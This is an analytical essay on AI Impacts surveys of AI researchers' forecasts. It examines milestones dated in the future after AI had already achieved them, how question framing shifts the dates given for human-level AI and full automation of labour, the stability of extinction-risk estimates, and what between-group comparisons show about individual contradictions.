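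In the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues deliberately reused all 32 tasks from 2016 in the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires, "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved", with only minor edits to the descriptions. Keeping the list fixed made the surveys comparable. It also lets readers check whether researchers base their dates on what AI can already do when they answer.

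Giving a future date for a poker milestone that AI has already reached is a factual error rather than a contradiction. Identifying such errors requires the exact wording of each task and the date AI achieved it.

### What the tasks demanded

Two writers have checked the list task by task. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander counted nine when he scored the 2022 forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay for the magazine Asterisk. They agree on eight, including poker. The table covers the clearest cases and some that are disputed or only appear to have been achieved. Its dates, as Alexander reports them, are the years by which the median 2022 respondent gave AI a 50% chance of achieving each task.

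| Task and conditions | 2022 forecast | What AI had done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2027 | Pluribus beat a champion in 2019 | Met before the survey, according to both |
| "Correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes", after training on different classes | 2025 | Alexander dates success to 2021 | Met before the survey, according to both |
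| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", given only a specification and examples | 2025 | OpenAI's Codex wrote such code in 2021 | Both count it as met, but "given only" is open to dispute |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place "as well as a typical human can" | 2027 | OpenAI released Whisper, a transcription model, in September 2022 | Levermore says met; Alexander is inconsistent |
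| Write a school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2025 | ChatGPT wrote such essays from November 2022, with disputed quality | Alexander says met in 2023; Levermore says not by February 2023 |
| Read a text aloud so that the recording "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener" | 2027 | Nothing that either writer accepted | Not met by early 2023 |
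| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, "given a video of the screen" | 2025 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players in 2019 | Not met |
| Beat the top Go players after practising on no more games than those players have | 2032 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | Not met |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2024 | Nothing that either writer accepted | Not met |

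Poker is the strongest case. Alexander reports that all three people who judged the milestones accepted that Pluribus had reached this one. The task requires only play good enough to win a tournament with thousands of entrants, not an actual win, though a strict reader could object that beating champions is different from winning such a tournament.

The Python task is less clear. Codex qualifies if "given only" a specification and some examples refers to what the user supplies when asking for the program, but not if it also covers training, because Codex learned from public code, which contains many copies of quicksort. The rest of the questionnaire doesn't settle this. The Go task explicitly limits training and other tasks explicitly allow extra training, but the Python task does neither.

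With Go and StarCraft, the opposite risk is marking respondents down for reading the tasks carefully. According to a note in the questionnaire, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. AlphaStar did not beat the very best players, and it did not play from a video of the screen. Respondents who gave future dates for these tasks may have known about both programs. High cost does not justify a late date, however. HLMI requires machines to work more cheaply than people, but none of the 32 task descriptions mentions cost, so an expensive demonstration counts.

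The two writers disagree about the history essay. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Levermore's analysis on the forum LessWrong, cites a teacher who marked two of ChatGPT's history essays at 9 out of 20 or lower. It also argues that somebody would have publicised a ChatGPT essay that earned high marks. That is a reasonable ground for doubting that AI had reached the milestone by February 2023, but a much weaker one for October 2023, when AI Impacts asked the question again and GPT-4 had been available for months.

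Alexander contradicts himself about transcription. In his table of the 2016 forecasts he dates success to 2022, but in his table of the 2022 forecasts he marks the same task as unmet. He contradicts himself in the same way about constructing a video of a scene from a new angle. Levermore counts both tasks as met, so Alexander's count of nine is, if anything, low.

### "Feasible" comes before "done"

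The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year. Any task that a laboratory did within a year of the survey was therefore already feasible on the day of the survey.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the 2022 survey closed. Alexander counts five milestones that it was the first to reach, including answering factual questions better than an expert. The median forecasts for these five were five, four, five, ten and nine years. Alexander says the right answer was three months. By the survey's definition it was zero, because a milestone counted as reached once a laboratory could meet it within a year, and the release of ChatGPT showed that OpenAI could.

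Levermore treats a task as feasible in early 2022 if a laboratory had publicly done it by February 2023. By this standard, he judged that ten of the 32 tasks were feasible some months before the 2022 survey opened in June. The survey's median forecasts for those ten ranged from three to ten years.

These ten errors are of two kinds. Dating poker years ahead meant missing or rejecting the published Pluribus result. Nobody outside OpenAI could have looked up ChatGPT in July 2022, so dating the ChatGPT tasks years ahead was a misjudgement of what laboratories could do.

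The definition also makes the failures in the table less certain. No program had beaten the best humans at Angry Birds, but the best-funded labs had little reason to try, and one of them might have managed it within a year. Levermore counts only public achievements and says his total is probably conservative. His 90% confidence interval for the number of tasks met is 7 to 15.

### Later dates, but mostly shorter waits

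Grace and colleagues compared the predicted dates for 18 tasks from 2016 with those in the later waves. The dates moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for 3. The 18 tasks are probably the same ones that the 2016 paper plotted on a chart, out of its 32. For the charted tasks, Alexander's figures show the same split between 2016 and 2022. The three tasks whose dates moved earlier were proving publishable theorems, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a bestseller.

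Most of the 15 dates moved later by less than the six years between the surveys, so the later dates don't mean researchers had become more pessimistic about those tasks. For reading text aloud, the median answer was ten years in 2016, or 2026, and five years in 2022, or 2027. The expected wait halved even though the date moved a year later. Across all 32 tasks, the typical date moved three years later.

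In Alexander's and Levermore's figures, the median wait grew between the 2016 and 2022 surveys for only two tasks. It rose from 8.5 years to 10 for Go with limited training, and from 3 years to 5 for poker. The 2016 respondents correctly expected machines to master poker by 2019, but the 2022 respondents, asked three years after that happened, still put it five years away.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, who expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks also moved earlier. The later dates given in 2022 are therefore not part of a steady trend.

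### How 0, 1 and 10 years become a date in the future

The wording of the question may have produced some of these dates. Respondents given fixed probabilities read a question beginning "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible", which suggests that the tasks are not feasible yet. They could answer zero, and Alexander says a few did.

Suppose three people estimate how many years it will be until AI has a 50% chance of being able to do a task. The first knows that AI has already done it and answers 0. The second thinks AI can almost do it and answers 1, and the third has heard nothing about it and answers 10. The median is 1 year, so the group's estimate is in the future even though one member answered correctly.

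Averaging curves instead of taking the median doesn't help much. Give each person the simplest kind of gamma curve, on which the probability after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is that person's own answer. The first person's curve jumps to 100% at once. The average of the three curves reaches 50% when

[1 + (1 − 2^(−t)) + (1 − 2^(−t/10))] / 3 = 0.5,

which gives t ≈ 0.84, or about ten months from now. If the second person had also answered 0, both methods would have given a date of today. The group gets a future date whenever fewer than half of its members say that AI has already done the task.

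Respondents given fixed years had even less chance to report an achievement, because the first year they were asked about was ten years away. Someone who is almost certain that a task is already feasible might answer 95% for ten years and nearly 100% after that. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it cannot put any of that 95% in the past. The curve above fits these answers if it crosses 50% after 2.3 years. Another gamma curve passes through 95% at ten years and differs from the first by less than a fifth of a percentage point at twenty, but it crosses 50% after 3.5 years. The 50% date therefore depends on how the analysts fit the curve, as well as on the respondent's answers.

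So many respondents may have known that AI had done a task even if its published date was one or two years ahead. But a few uninformed respondents cannot explain the five-year median for poker. Alexander's figures are medians of the numbers people wrote down, with no curve fitted to them, so at least half of the people asked answered five years or more.

### Why so many researchers got it wrong

Alexander considers whether these were trick questions. Respondents who knew that a machine had beaten poker champions may have been so surprised to see poker on a list of future milestones that they assumed they had misunderstood the task. He tests this explanation with the five ChatGPT tasks, which nobody had publicly achieved at the time, so they should have seemed like ordinary questions. If surprise was pushing the dates back, those five should have received earlier dates than the tasks AI had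 already done. Respondents instead placed them four to ten years away, compared with three to five years for poker, Python and image grouping.

This comparison is useful but rough, because the tasks in the two groups differ in difficulty. It also cannot detect an effect that applies equally to every task. For example, the words "How many years until" may add a few years to the answers whether or not AI has already done the task.

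Some respondents plausibly didn't know that AI had already reached these milestones. In 2023 each respondent received four tasks out of 39, so a computer vision specialist could easily have been asked about poker, and researchers can publish at a machine-learning conference without following poker AI. The changes between 2022 and 2023 also suggest that news affects forecasts. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the average forecast moved 5.0 years earlier for answering questions without definite answers and 2.7 years earlier for transcription. ChatGPT and Whisper had been released between the two surveys. The forecasts for poker and image grouping changed by 1.0 and 0.2 years, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. Respondents seem to have updated on recent news, which did little to change their forecasts for tasks that AI had mastered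 years before.

The Python forecast is more likely to reflect a strict reading of "given only" or doubts about the quality of the code than ignorance of what AI could do. Many machine-learning researchers write Python, and Codex had been public for about a year. Respondents with either reason were not necessarily mistaken, but we can't tell them apart from those who didn't know, because respondents weren't asked whether AI had already done the task.

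Alexander thinks respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than starting from the present state of AI. He draws on Platt's Law, the observation, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Thirty years sounds hopeful without committing anyone to a particular obstacle or breakthrough. For an individual task, a respondent might express "hard, but people are working on it" as six years. That answer sounds as sensible in 2022 as in 2016, and is absurd only if AI has done the task in the meantime.

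Alexander's figures support this more strongly than he points out. In 2022, the median wait was exactly five years for 16 of the 32 tasks, including poker, folding laundry, assembling any Lego set and matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition. Six more tasks had a median of exactly ten years. In 2016, the most common median was ten years, for 15 tasks. People naturally use round numbers when guessing about the future, but when half of a varied list gets the same one, the answers contain little information about the particular tasks. This may be one reason Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did.

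It also casts doubt on the apparent success of the 2016 forecasts. Alexander scored them as too early six times and too late six times. Levermore estimated that respondents had expected AI to manage nine of the tasks by early 2022, and he counted ten that it had. If people mostly answered five or ten years, and AI happened to manage many of the tasks in about that time, the forecasts would look accurate even if respondents knew little about when to expect each one.

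Levermore has some evidence against this. He scored the 2016 forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better, and got 0.21. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. The 2016 respondents therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks were easier, though he reports only one shuffle. The forecasts also changed between surveys, which one wouldn't expect if respondents always named the same number of years. The median for publishable theorems fell from 50 years in 2016 to 15 in 2022, and the median for the Putnam competition fell from 35 to 5.

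These results are best explained by researchers answering from a mixture of vague impressions and round numbers. They could tell hard tasks from easy ones and noticed the major advances, but many did not check whether AI could already do a particular task. By October 2023 they had clearly noticed language models, since the two earliest dates for the 39 milestones were for simple Python code and the history essay. Angry Birds had the third earliest date, ahead of poker, although AI had still not mastered it when Alexander and Levermore checked earlier that year.

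## How far do answers move when the question is reworded?

If many respondents answer from vague impressions and round numbers, the form of a question should strongly affect their answers. In the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The two groups had 875 and 837 people, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size.

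The published forecast of 24 years is partly a product of the survey's design. Fixed probabilities alone would have given a headline date of 2040 instead of 2047, and fixed years alone would have given 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop since 2022 that made the news. The drop is still informative because both surveys used the same two framings. Even the fixed-years framing alone gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years that both framings combined gave in 2022.

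### Supplying years or supplying probabilities

The raw answers show the same doubling before any curve fitting. In Adamczewski's summary, the median answer under fixed probabilities was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the median answer under fixed years was a 50% chance within 40 years. Comparing these medians is fair because if half of a group says the chance of HLMI reaches 50% within 20 years, at least half of that group should answer 50% or more when asked about 20 years. The fixed-years group's median for 20 years was 30%.

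The two groups gave different answers about when machines will be able to do the job of a retail salesperson. Among respondents given fixed years, the median probability for 2043, twenty years after the survey, was 50%. Among those given fixed probabilities, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner, which implies a probability of at least 50% for that year. At most three-quarters of the fixed-years group can have given a probability that high, because a quarter gave 30% or less. For 2073, the fixed-years group's median probability was 90%, while more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 90% before then.

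The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* found an effect of similar size. Among 289 newly contacted researchers, asking for years at fixed probabilities, rather than probabilities at fixed years, shortened the time to a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 43%. The paper gives 57%, but its coefficient of −0.570 is on a logarithmic scale. Since e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, the wait was 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The survey team asks anyone who cites this result to add that it would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against chance findings when a study tests many variables. That caveat matters less because the other surveys found the same effect.

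Nobody has established why the framing matters, and the 2019 team lists the question as one for future research. Respondents may take the years they are offered as a hint about the sensible range. If so, offering 10, 20 and 40 years would make their estimates later for near events and earlier for distant ones. The FAOL answers support this idea a little, because the median respondents in the two groups reached 10% at 40 and 50 years, a much smaller difference. But if the hint were the only cause, the fixed-years answers for such a distant event should have been earlier, and they were still later.

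### Asking about progress instead of dates

The survey also estimated indirectly when human-level AI would arrive. Respondents gave the area of AI they had worked in longest, their years in it, and their estimate of how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then assumed that progress would continue at the rate each person's answers implied. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL when respondents forecast them directly.

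The analysts call 19 years a very rough estimate, and it may be too long for two reasons. First, it assumes steady progress, but in 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Second, the formula in the paper divides the years worked by the share of the distance covered, which gives the total time from the day the person started, not the time remaining. Someone who has seen an area cover 20% of the distance in five years gets 5 / 0.20 = 25 years, but five of those have already passed. If the analysts used the formula as printed, the correct median is some years below 19.

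The 19-year figure is a median, so it describes a typical area, whereas HLMI requires every task. Half of the areas would take longer than 19 years, and the slowest could take a century, so the figure does not by itself support the HLMI date over the FAOL date, even though 19 is much closer to 24 than to 93. The areas also include both things AI can do, such as speech recognition, and methods, such as reinforcement learning. Grace and colleagues point out that a few very successful methods might be enough to automate everything. The projection does show that many researchers see their own area as fairly close to human level, which fits badly with a 93-year wait unless a few kinds of work are far harder than the rest.

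### The same people three years later

Forecasts can also change when the same people are asked again. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 wave, received 84 replies, and matched 49 of them to earlier HLMI forecasts. For those 49 respondents, the combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The definition and framing were the same both times, so rewording did not cause the change.

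Instability may not explain all of those fourteen years. The change is not statistically significant in so small a group, and people could have changed their minds for good reasons in the three years between the surveys. During that time, Google released BERT, an influential language model, and Pluribus beat professional poker players. These systems might have led some researchers to expect human-level AI sooner, while others might have seen the systems' limits and expected it later.

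Answers under the two framings changed by different amounts between the surveys. The 27 people given fixed probabilities hardly changed their view. Their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the date from 2063 to 2059. The 22 people given fixed years became much more doubtful. Their median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, though it should have risen slightly if their views had stayed the same, because forty years from 2019 ends three years later than forty years from 2016. The change was significant in the fixed-years group (p = 0.03) but not in the fixed-probabilities group (p = 0.86). News about AI should have moved both groups in the same direction. With so few people, though, a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the groups really differed.

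The newly contacted researchers in 2019 got a definition that was easier to satisfy. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all of them, better than the median person paid to do them, regardless of cost. The new respondents put this milestone in 2060, later than the 2016 respondents' date of 2058 (recalculated by the same method), even though an easier milestone should come sooner. Counted from the year of each survey, the wait was 41 years for the easier milestone and 42 for the harder one.

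Respondents may have answered a general question about human-level AI without paying much attention to the conditions. Or researchers may have become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, which would have hidden the effect of the easier definition. The repeat respondents' later date under the old definition fits the second explanation, but there were only 49 of them.

### Extinction: steady medians and a factor of a million

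Answers about human extinction look much more stable. In 2023, respondents received one of three versions of a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% for the plain version, 10% when the question specified that the outcome resulted from human inability to control AI, and 5% when it covered only the next 100 years. Everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, and the median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was again 5%. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher gives extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance and that this result is robust to wording.

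These medians are less informative than they look, because many people choose round numbers like 5% and 10%. In the plain version, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% in the version about control. That difference raised the median from 5% to 10%, though it could easily be chance in groups of 1,321 and 661 people. In the 100-year version, the share was 41%. This larger difference from the plain version is probably real, and a shorter period should lower the answers, but the median stayed at 5%. The version about control should not have had a higher median than the plain version, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction.

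AI Impacts deserves credit for testing several versions of the extinction question, and none moved the typical answer by more than a factor of two. But all of them asked for a percentage. The HLMI answers doubled when the survey changed the kind of number respondents had to give, and AI Impacts did not test that change with the extinction question.

Grace and colleagues describe an experiment on the public in which Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates, in different ways, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". Their estimates were lower than those of graduates asked differently by a factor of almost a million. A full factor of a million would turn 5% into one chance in 20 million.

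In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace thinks it unlikely that researchers who write "5%" also mean something far smaller. A person whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny probabilities. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once, and that the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable.

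Her first two arguments work well against the idea that researchers rounded up a tiny number, but less well against the possibility that many had no particular number in mind and chose 5% because it sounds small but not negligible. Such people might choose something quite different after reading about lightning. That wouldn't make the lower answer correct, since an example of 1 in 300,000 suggests a range just as a percentage scale does. The experiment also changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell from the comparison which had the effect.

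Grace also expects that if the effect were common, people who thought more about AI risk would come across other unlikely events and lower their estimates. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. This is some evidence for her view, but she and her colleagues acknowledge that people who are already worried are also more likely to spend time on the subject. The 2023 survey did not use the odds format with AI researchers, who may be harder to sway than the public because they work with numbers.

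### Which changes matter

A forecast of a well-defined event should change when the event changes, but not when only the answer format does. The survey found nearly the opposite. Changing the format doubled the predicted time until HLMI, while an easier definition of human-level AI had no visible effect and a 100-year limit on the extinction question had a small one. Minor additions to a question also seem to make little difference. Grace and colleagues added a fifth example to their description of AI safety research for half of the respondents, and this did not detectably change opinions on how much society should prioritize it.

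The exception is the switch from tasks to occupations, which had a very large effect, though it came with other differences between the questions.

| Change to the question | Answers before and after | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying probabilities instead of years (HLMI, 2023) | 17 years → 34 years | Twice as long |
| The same change in the 2019 survey | Ratio only | About 1.8 times as long |
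| All occupations instead of all tasks (2023) | 24 years → 93 years | Nearly four times as long |
| Progress in one's own area instead of a date for HLMI (2023) | 24 years → 19 years | A fifth shorter, but for a different event |
| More than 90% of tasks instead of every task (2016 and 2019) | 42 years → 41 years | None visible, with three years between the surveys |
| Extinction through loss of control instead of through AI in general (2023) | Median 5% → 10% | Share giving at least 10% rose by 4 points, possibly by chance |
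| Extinction within 100 years instead of at any time (2023) | Median 5% → 5% | Share giving at least 10% fell by 6 points |
| One more example of AI safety research (2023) | No detectable change | None visible |
| Odds and examples of unlikely events (the public, on existential risk) | Ratio only | Nearly a million times lower |

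## Does a contradiction between two groups show that individuals contradict themselves?

Most of the contradictions described so far are between groups. One set of researchers dated HLMI and another dated FAOL, so a researcher who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 may never have seen the FAOL question. If she had, she might have given FAOL a 60% chance by then, which would be consistent with her HLMI answer.

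Suppose one builder gives a house a 50% chance of being finished by the end of June, and a different builder gives its kitchen a 20% chance of being finished by then. The builders disagree, but neither has contradicted himself. Comparing different people's answers to two questions is called a between-respondent comparison. To show that someone has contradicted themselves, a researcher needs a within-respondent comparison, in which the same person answers both questions.

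Comparing answers from different people can still show that some of them would contradict themselves, provided the questions are assigned at random. AI Impacts did assign them at random, so the HLMI group's average answer also estimates what the FAOL group would have said about HLMI, and vice versa. This gives two averages for the same population, but it doesn't show how any one person would answer both questions.

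### How many people must contradict themselves?

Let h be the probability that a person would assign to HLMI arriving within 20 years, and f the probability they would assign to FAOL arriving in that time. The survey records only one of these numbers for each person. If HLMI entails FAOL, h − f is zero or negative for a coherent person.

If everyone were coherent, the average of h − f would also be zero or negative, so the average HLMI answer could not exceed the average FAOL answer. But among respondents given fixed years in 2023, the HLMI average was 34.7% and the FAOL average was 12.3%, a difference of 22.4 percentage points. Some people must therefore have an h above their f.

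Call the share of such people s. Each of them can have an h at most 100 points above their f, and everyone else has a difference of zero or less. So

average(h) − average(f) ≤ s × 100 points + (1 − s) × 0,

which means that s is at least 22.4%. More than a fifth of the respondents would contradict themselves.

This minimum is very cautious. The true share could be as low as 22.4% only if the people who contradict themselves were certain of HLMI and gave FAOL no chance, while everyone else gave the two events equal probabilities. If the people who contradict themselves rate HLMI 40 points more likely than FAOL on average, they must make up at least 56% of respondents.

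The longest periods in the survey give a higher minimum. The average probability was 54.6% for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7% for FAOL within 50 years. A coherent person's probability of FAOL within 50 years is at least as high as their probability of FAOL within 40 years, which is at least as high as their probability of HLMI within 40 years. The difference between the averages therefore implies that at least about 30% of respondents hold contradictory views.

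Adamczewski also reports the spread of the answers, which raises the minimum again. About 85% of the HLMI group gave HLMI at least a 4% chance within 20 years, and half of the FAOL group gave FAOL a 2% chance or less. If 85% of a population would give the first answer and 50% would give the second, at least 35% would give both, because 85 + 50 − 100 = 35.

The fixed-probabilities answers lead to the same share of respondents with a much larger gap than the one between 4% and 2%, which may seem too small to matter. In that format, about 85% of the HLMI group expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50% within 50 years, and half of the FAOL group expected the chance of FAOL to take at least 70 years to reach 50%. So at least 35% of respondents would date HLMI twenty or more years before FAOL.

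With 837 HLMI answers and roughly 390 FAOL answers under fixed years, sampling error could lower the 22% to about 18%, even if individual answers varied as widely as the averages allow. It could lower the 35% to about 30%.

The real share could also be far higher. People who expect HLMI early probably tend to expect FAOL early too. If everyone had the same rank in both sets of answers, the person at the 15th percentile would give HLMI 4% and FAOL 0%, the middle person 30% and 2%, and the person at the 85th percentile 75% and 30%, so nearly everyone would contradict themselves. The group data don't show where between a third and nearly all the true share lies.

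Averages in the right order don't prove that individuals are coherent, either. If half of a population gave HLMI 60% and FAOL 20%, and the other half gave them 10% and 50%, both averages would be 35%, even though the first half contradicted themselves. So the sensible order of the single-task forecasts doesn't show that each respondent would put the tasks in that order.

### What the calculation assumes

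The calculation assumes that respondents understand "task" in the HLMI question broadly enough to include everything that "occupation" covers in the FAOL question. A researcher who thinks of tasks as short, well-specified assignments can give HLMI 35% and FAOL 12% without contradiction, because she has two different events in mind. Each such person can account for as much of the gap as a person who contradicts herself. The minimum of 35% therefore applies to both kinds of people together, and in principle it could consist entirely of people with a narrow idea of a task.

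The minimum also holds only if HLMI entails FAOL under the conditions that each question sets. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. If everyone thought there was a 10% chance of such a disruption within 20 years, the average probability of HLMI without the assumption could be as low as 31.2%, and the minimum from the averages would fall from 22% to 19%. If HLMI doesn't entail FAOL, there is no minimum, because a person could then give HLMI any probability above FAOL's without contradicting themselves.

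The last assumption is that a person's answer doesn't depend on the questions before it. Grace and colleagues put the FAOL question after five questions about jobs, which the HLMI respondents may not have seen. Suppose every researcher would give both events 35% if asked before the job questions, but thinking about surgeons and the last job to disappear lowers the FAOL answer to 12%. The survey would then produce nearly the same averages as it did, even though no researcher would contradict themselves if asked both questions before the ones about jobs.

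If this assumption fails but the other two hold, the calculation still shows that at least a third of individuals would give incompatible answers when asked the HLMI question on one occasion and the whole series of FAOL questions on another, without remembering their earlier answers. Their answers would be unstable, but they might never hold both opinions at once, and they might correct one as soon as they saw both.

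### When 9 is larger than 221

The best-known warning against comparing separate groups comes from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. In 1999 he asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 was, and another group to rate 221, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The average rating was higher for 9 than for 221.

Presumably nobody in either group thought that 9 was larger than 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compare 9 with other small numbers, where it is near the top, and 221 with numbers in the hundreds, where it is near the bottom. Two people using the same scale can therefore be answering different questions.

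In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 444 people and got average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. The averages differ by 1.59 points, and the largest possible difference on the scale is nine points. By the minimum-share calculation, at least 1.59 / 9, or about 18%, of people should therefore rate 9 above 221 when asked about both. The calculation gives this absurd result because it wrongly assumes that both groups use the scale in the same way.

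The same researchers found that Birnbaum's explanation of his own result was wrong. When people rated the numbers with an unnumbered slider, the order reversed, with 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221. It also reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000. On the original scale, more than half of the people who rated 9 gave it a 9, apparently confusing the number they were judging with their rating. Nobody could do that with 221, because the scale stopped at 10.

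Two new experiments supported the general warning. On the slider, people shown 009 rated it smaller than other people rated 9, and people shown −2 rated it larger than others rated 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The zeros in 009 suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and −2 makes people think of negative numbers. Leong and colleagues conclude that separate groups can seem to contradict each other when no individual holds a contradictory belief.

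This warning applies less to the AI survey, because probabilities and years have fixed meanings. Whether a number is "large" depends on what it is compared with, but a 35% chance by 2043 is higher than a 12% chance by 2043 whatever the respondent has in mind. The mistake that produced Birnbaum's result also can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since both groups answered in the same format.

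The phrases "every task" and "all occupations" can bring different examples to mind. If researchers think of folding laundry when they read one phrase and of running a laboratory when they read the other, they are judging different amounts of work. The two groups are then using percentages in the same way to estimate the chances of different events.

### Do contradictions survive when people see both questions?

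Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, using an indisputable rule of probability. A conjunction, which is a claim that two things are both true, cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

They ran one experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probabilities of events in the following year. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

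As in the AI survey, each analyst saw only one description, and the event with more conditions got the higher probability. The entailment is much clearer here than between HLMI and FAOL, because the longer description repeats the shorter one and adds to it. So a group of professional forecasters can still contradict itself in this way. But the experiment doesn't show whether an analyst who saw both descriptions would have made the same mistake.

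Tversky and Kahneman used both designs for another problem, about Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy, cared deeply about social justice as a student and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Separate groups ranked statements about her by probability, with "bank teller" in one group's list and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" in the other's. The longer statement ranked higher. When Tversky and Kahneman put both statements in one list, most people still ranked the longer one higher. Even when they removed every other statement, 85% of 142 students chose the longer one as more probable.

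Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. This would be a natural reading when the two statements appear together, and it would remove the contradiction. To prevent it, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share who preferred the conjunction fell to 57%. How people understood the statement may therefore explain a good part of the original effect, but more than half still broke the rule.

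Training also made a difference, but 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake of rating the conjunction as more probable when they saw both statements. AI researchers use probability in their work, so they may be closer to this group than to the undergraduates.

Other contradictions disappear when people see both options. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered an average of $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger, $32 against $30.

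Psychologists call these two situations separate and joint evaluation. A person who sees one set notices the broken cups but has no easy way to judge whether 31 intact pieces is a lot. Seeing both sets makes the comparison obvious. In this example, the between-group result wrongly predicts what people do when they can compare the sets.

The HLMI and FAOL questions might work like the dinnerware example or the Linda example. Someone who had just given HLMI a 35% chance could notice that jobs consist of tasks and change her FAOL answer. Or she could assume that AI Impacts meant two different things because it asked two questions, and define "task" more narrowly than if she had been asked only one. Asking the same person both questions can therefore change how she interprets them, as well as reveal a contradiction.

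A within-respondent comparison is therefore not a neutral test of what people believed beforehand. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, lists the usual objections that practice, sensitization and carry-over from one condition can affect responses in the next. He adds that seeing only one condition, as respondents do in a between-respondent design, is also a context. So an HLMI answer given without any mention of jobs is no freer of context than one given after a question about surgeons.

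### What the survey data can test within one person

Grace and colleagues published the anonymized answers. One person's HLMI and FAOL forecasts can't be compared using this data, but it does allow other tests that compare answers from the same person.

| Test | People available in 2023 | What would be a contradiction | Count in Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event at several dates | 2,752 | A lower probability for a later year | 206 people |
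| A named occupation and FAOL | Up to 774 | FAOL more probable than the automation of that occupation by the same year | Not reported |
| The person's own "last job" and FAOL | Up to 774 | FAOL more probable than the automation of that job by the same year | Not reported |
| A task that HLMI includes and HLMI | About 150 for each task | HLMI more probable than that task by the same year | Not reported |

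In 2023, 206 people (196 according to another passage in the paper) gave falling probabilities. They were 7.5% of those whose answers the analysts checked, up from 5.3% in 2022.

These mistakes were concentrated in relatively few people. Respondents gave an average of about six and a half dated forecasts each, and about 3% of all forecasts had falling probabilities. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, roughly 500 people would have made at least one, but only 206 did. Those 206 people made an average of 2.7 each, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the format than occasional carelessness.

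The 7.5% is also far below the minimum of 35% for HLMI and FAOL. Respondents enter the three pairs for an event in a single question, where a falling probability is easy to see, but to notice the conflict between HLMI and FAOL they have to compare answers to two questions and think about what a job consists of. The difference is consistent with people mostly avoiding contradictions they can see, though the two rules also differ in difficulty.

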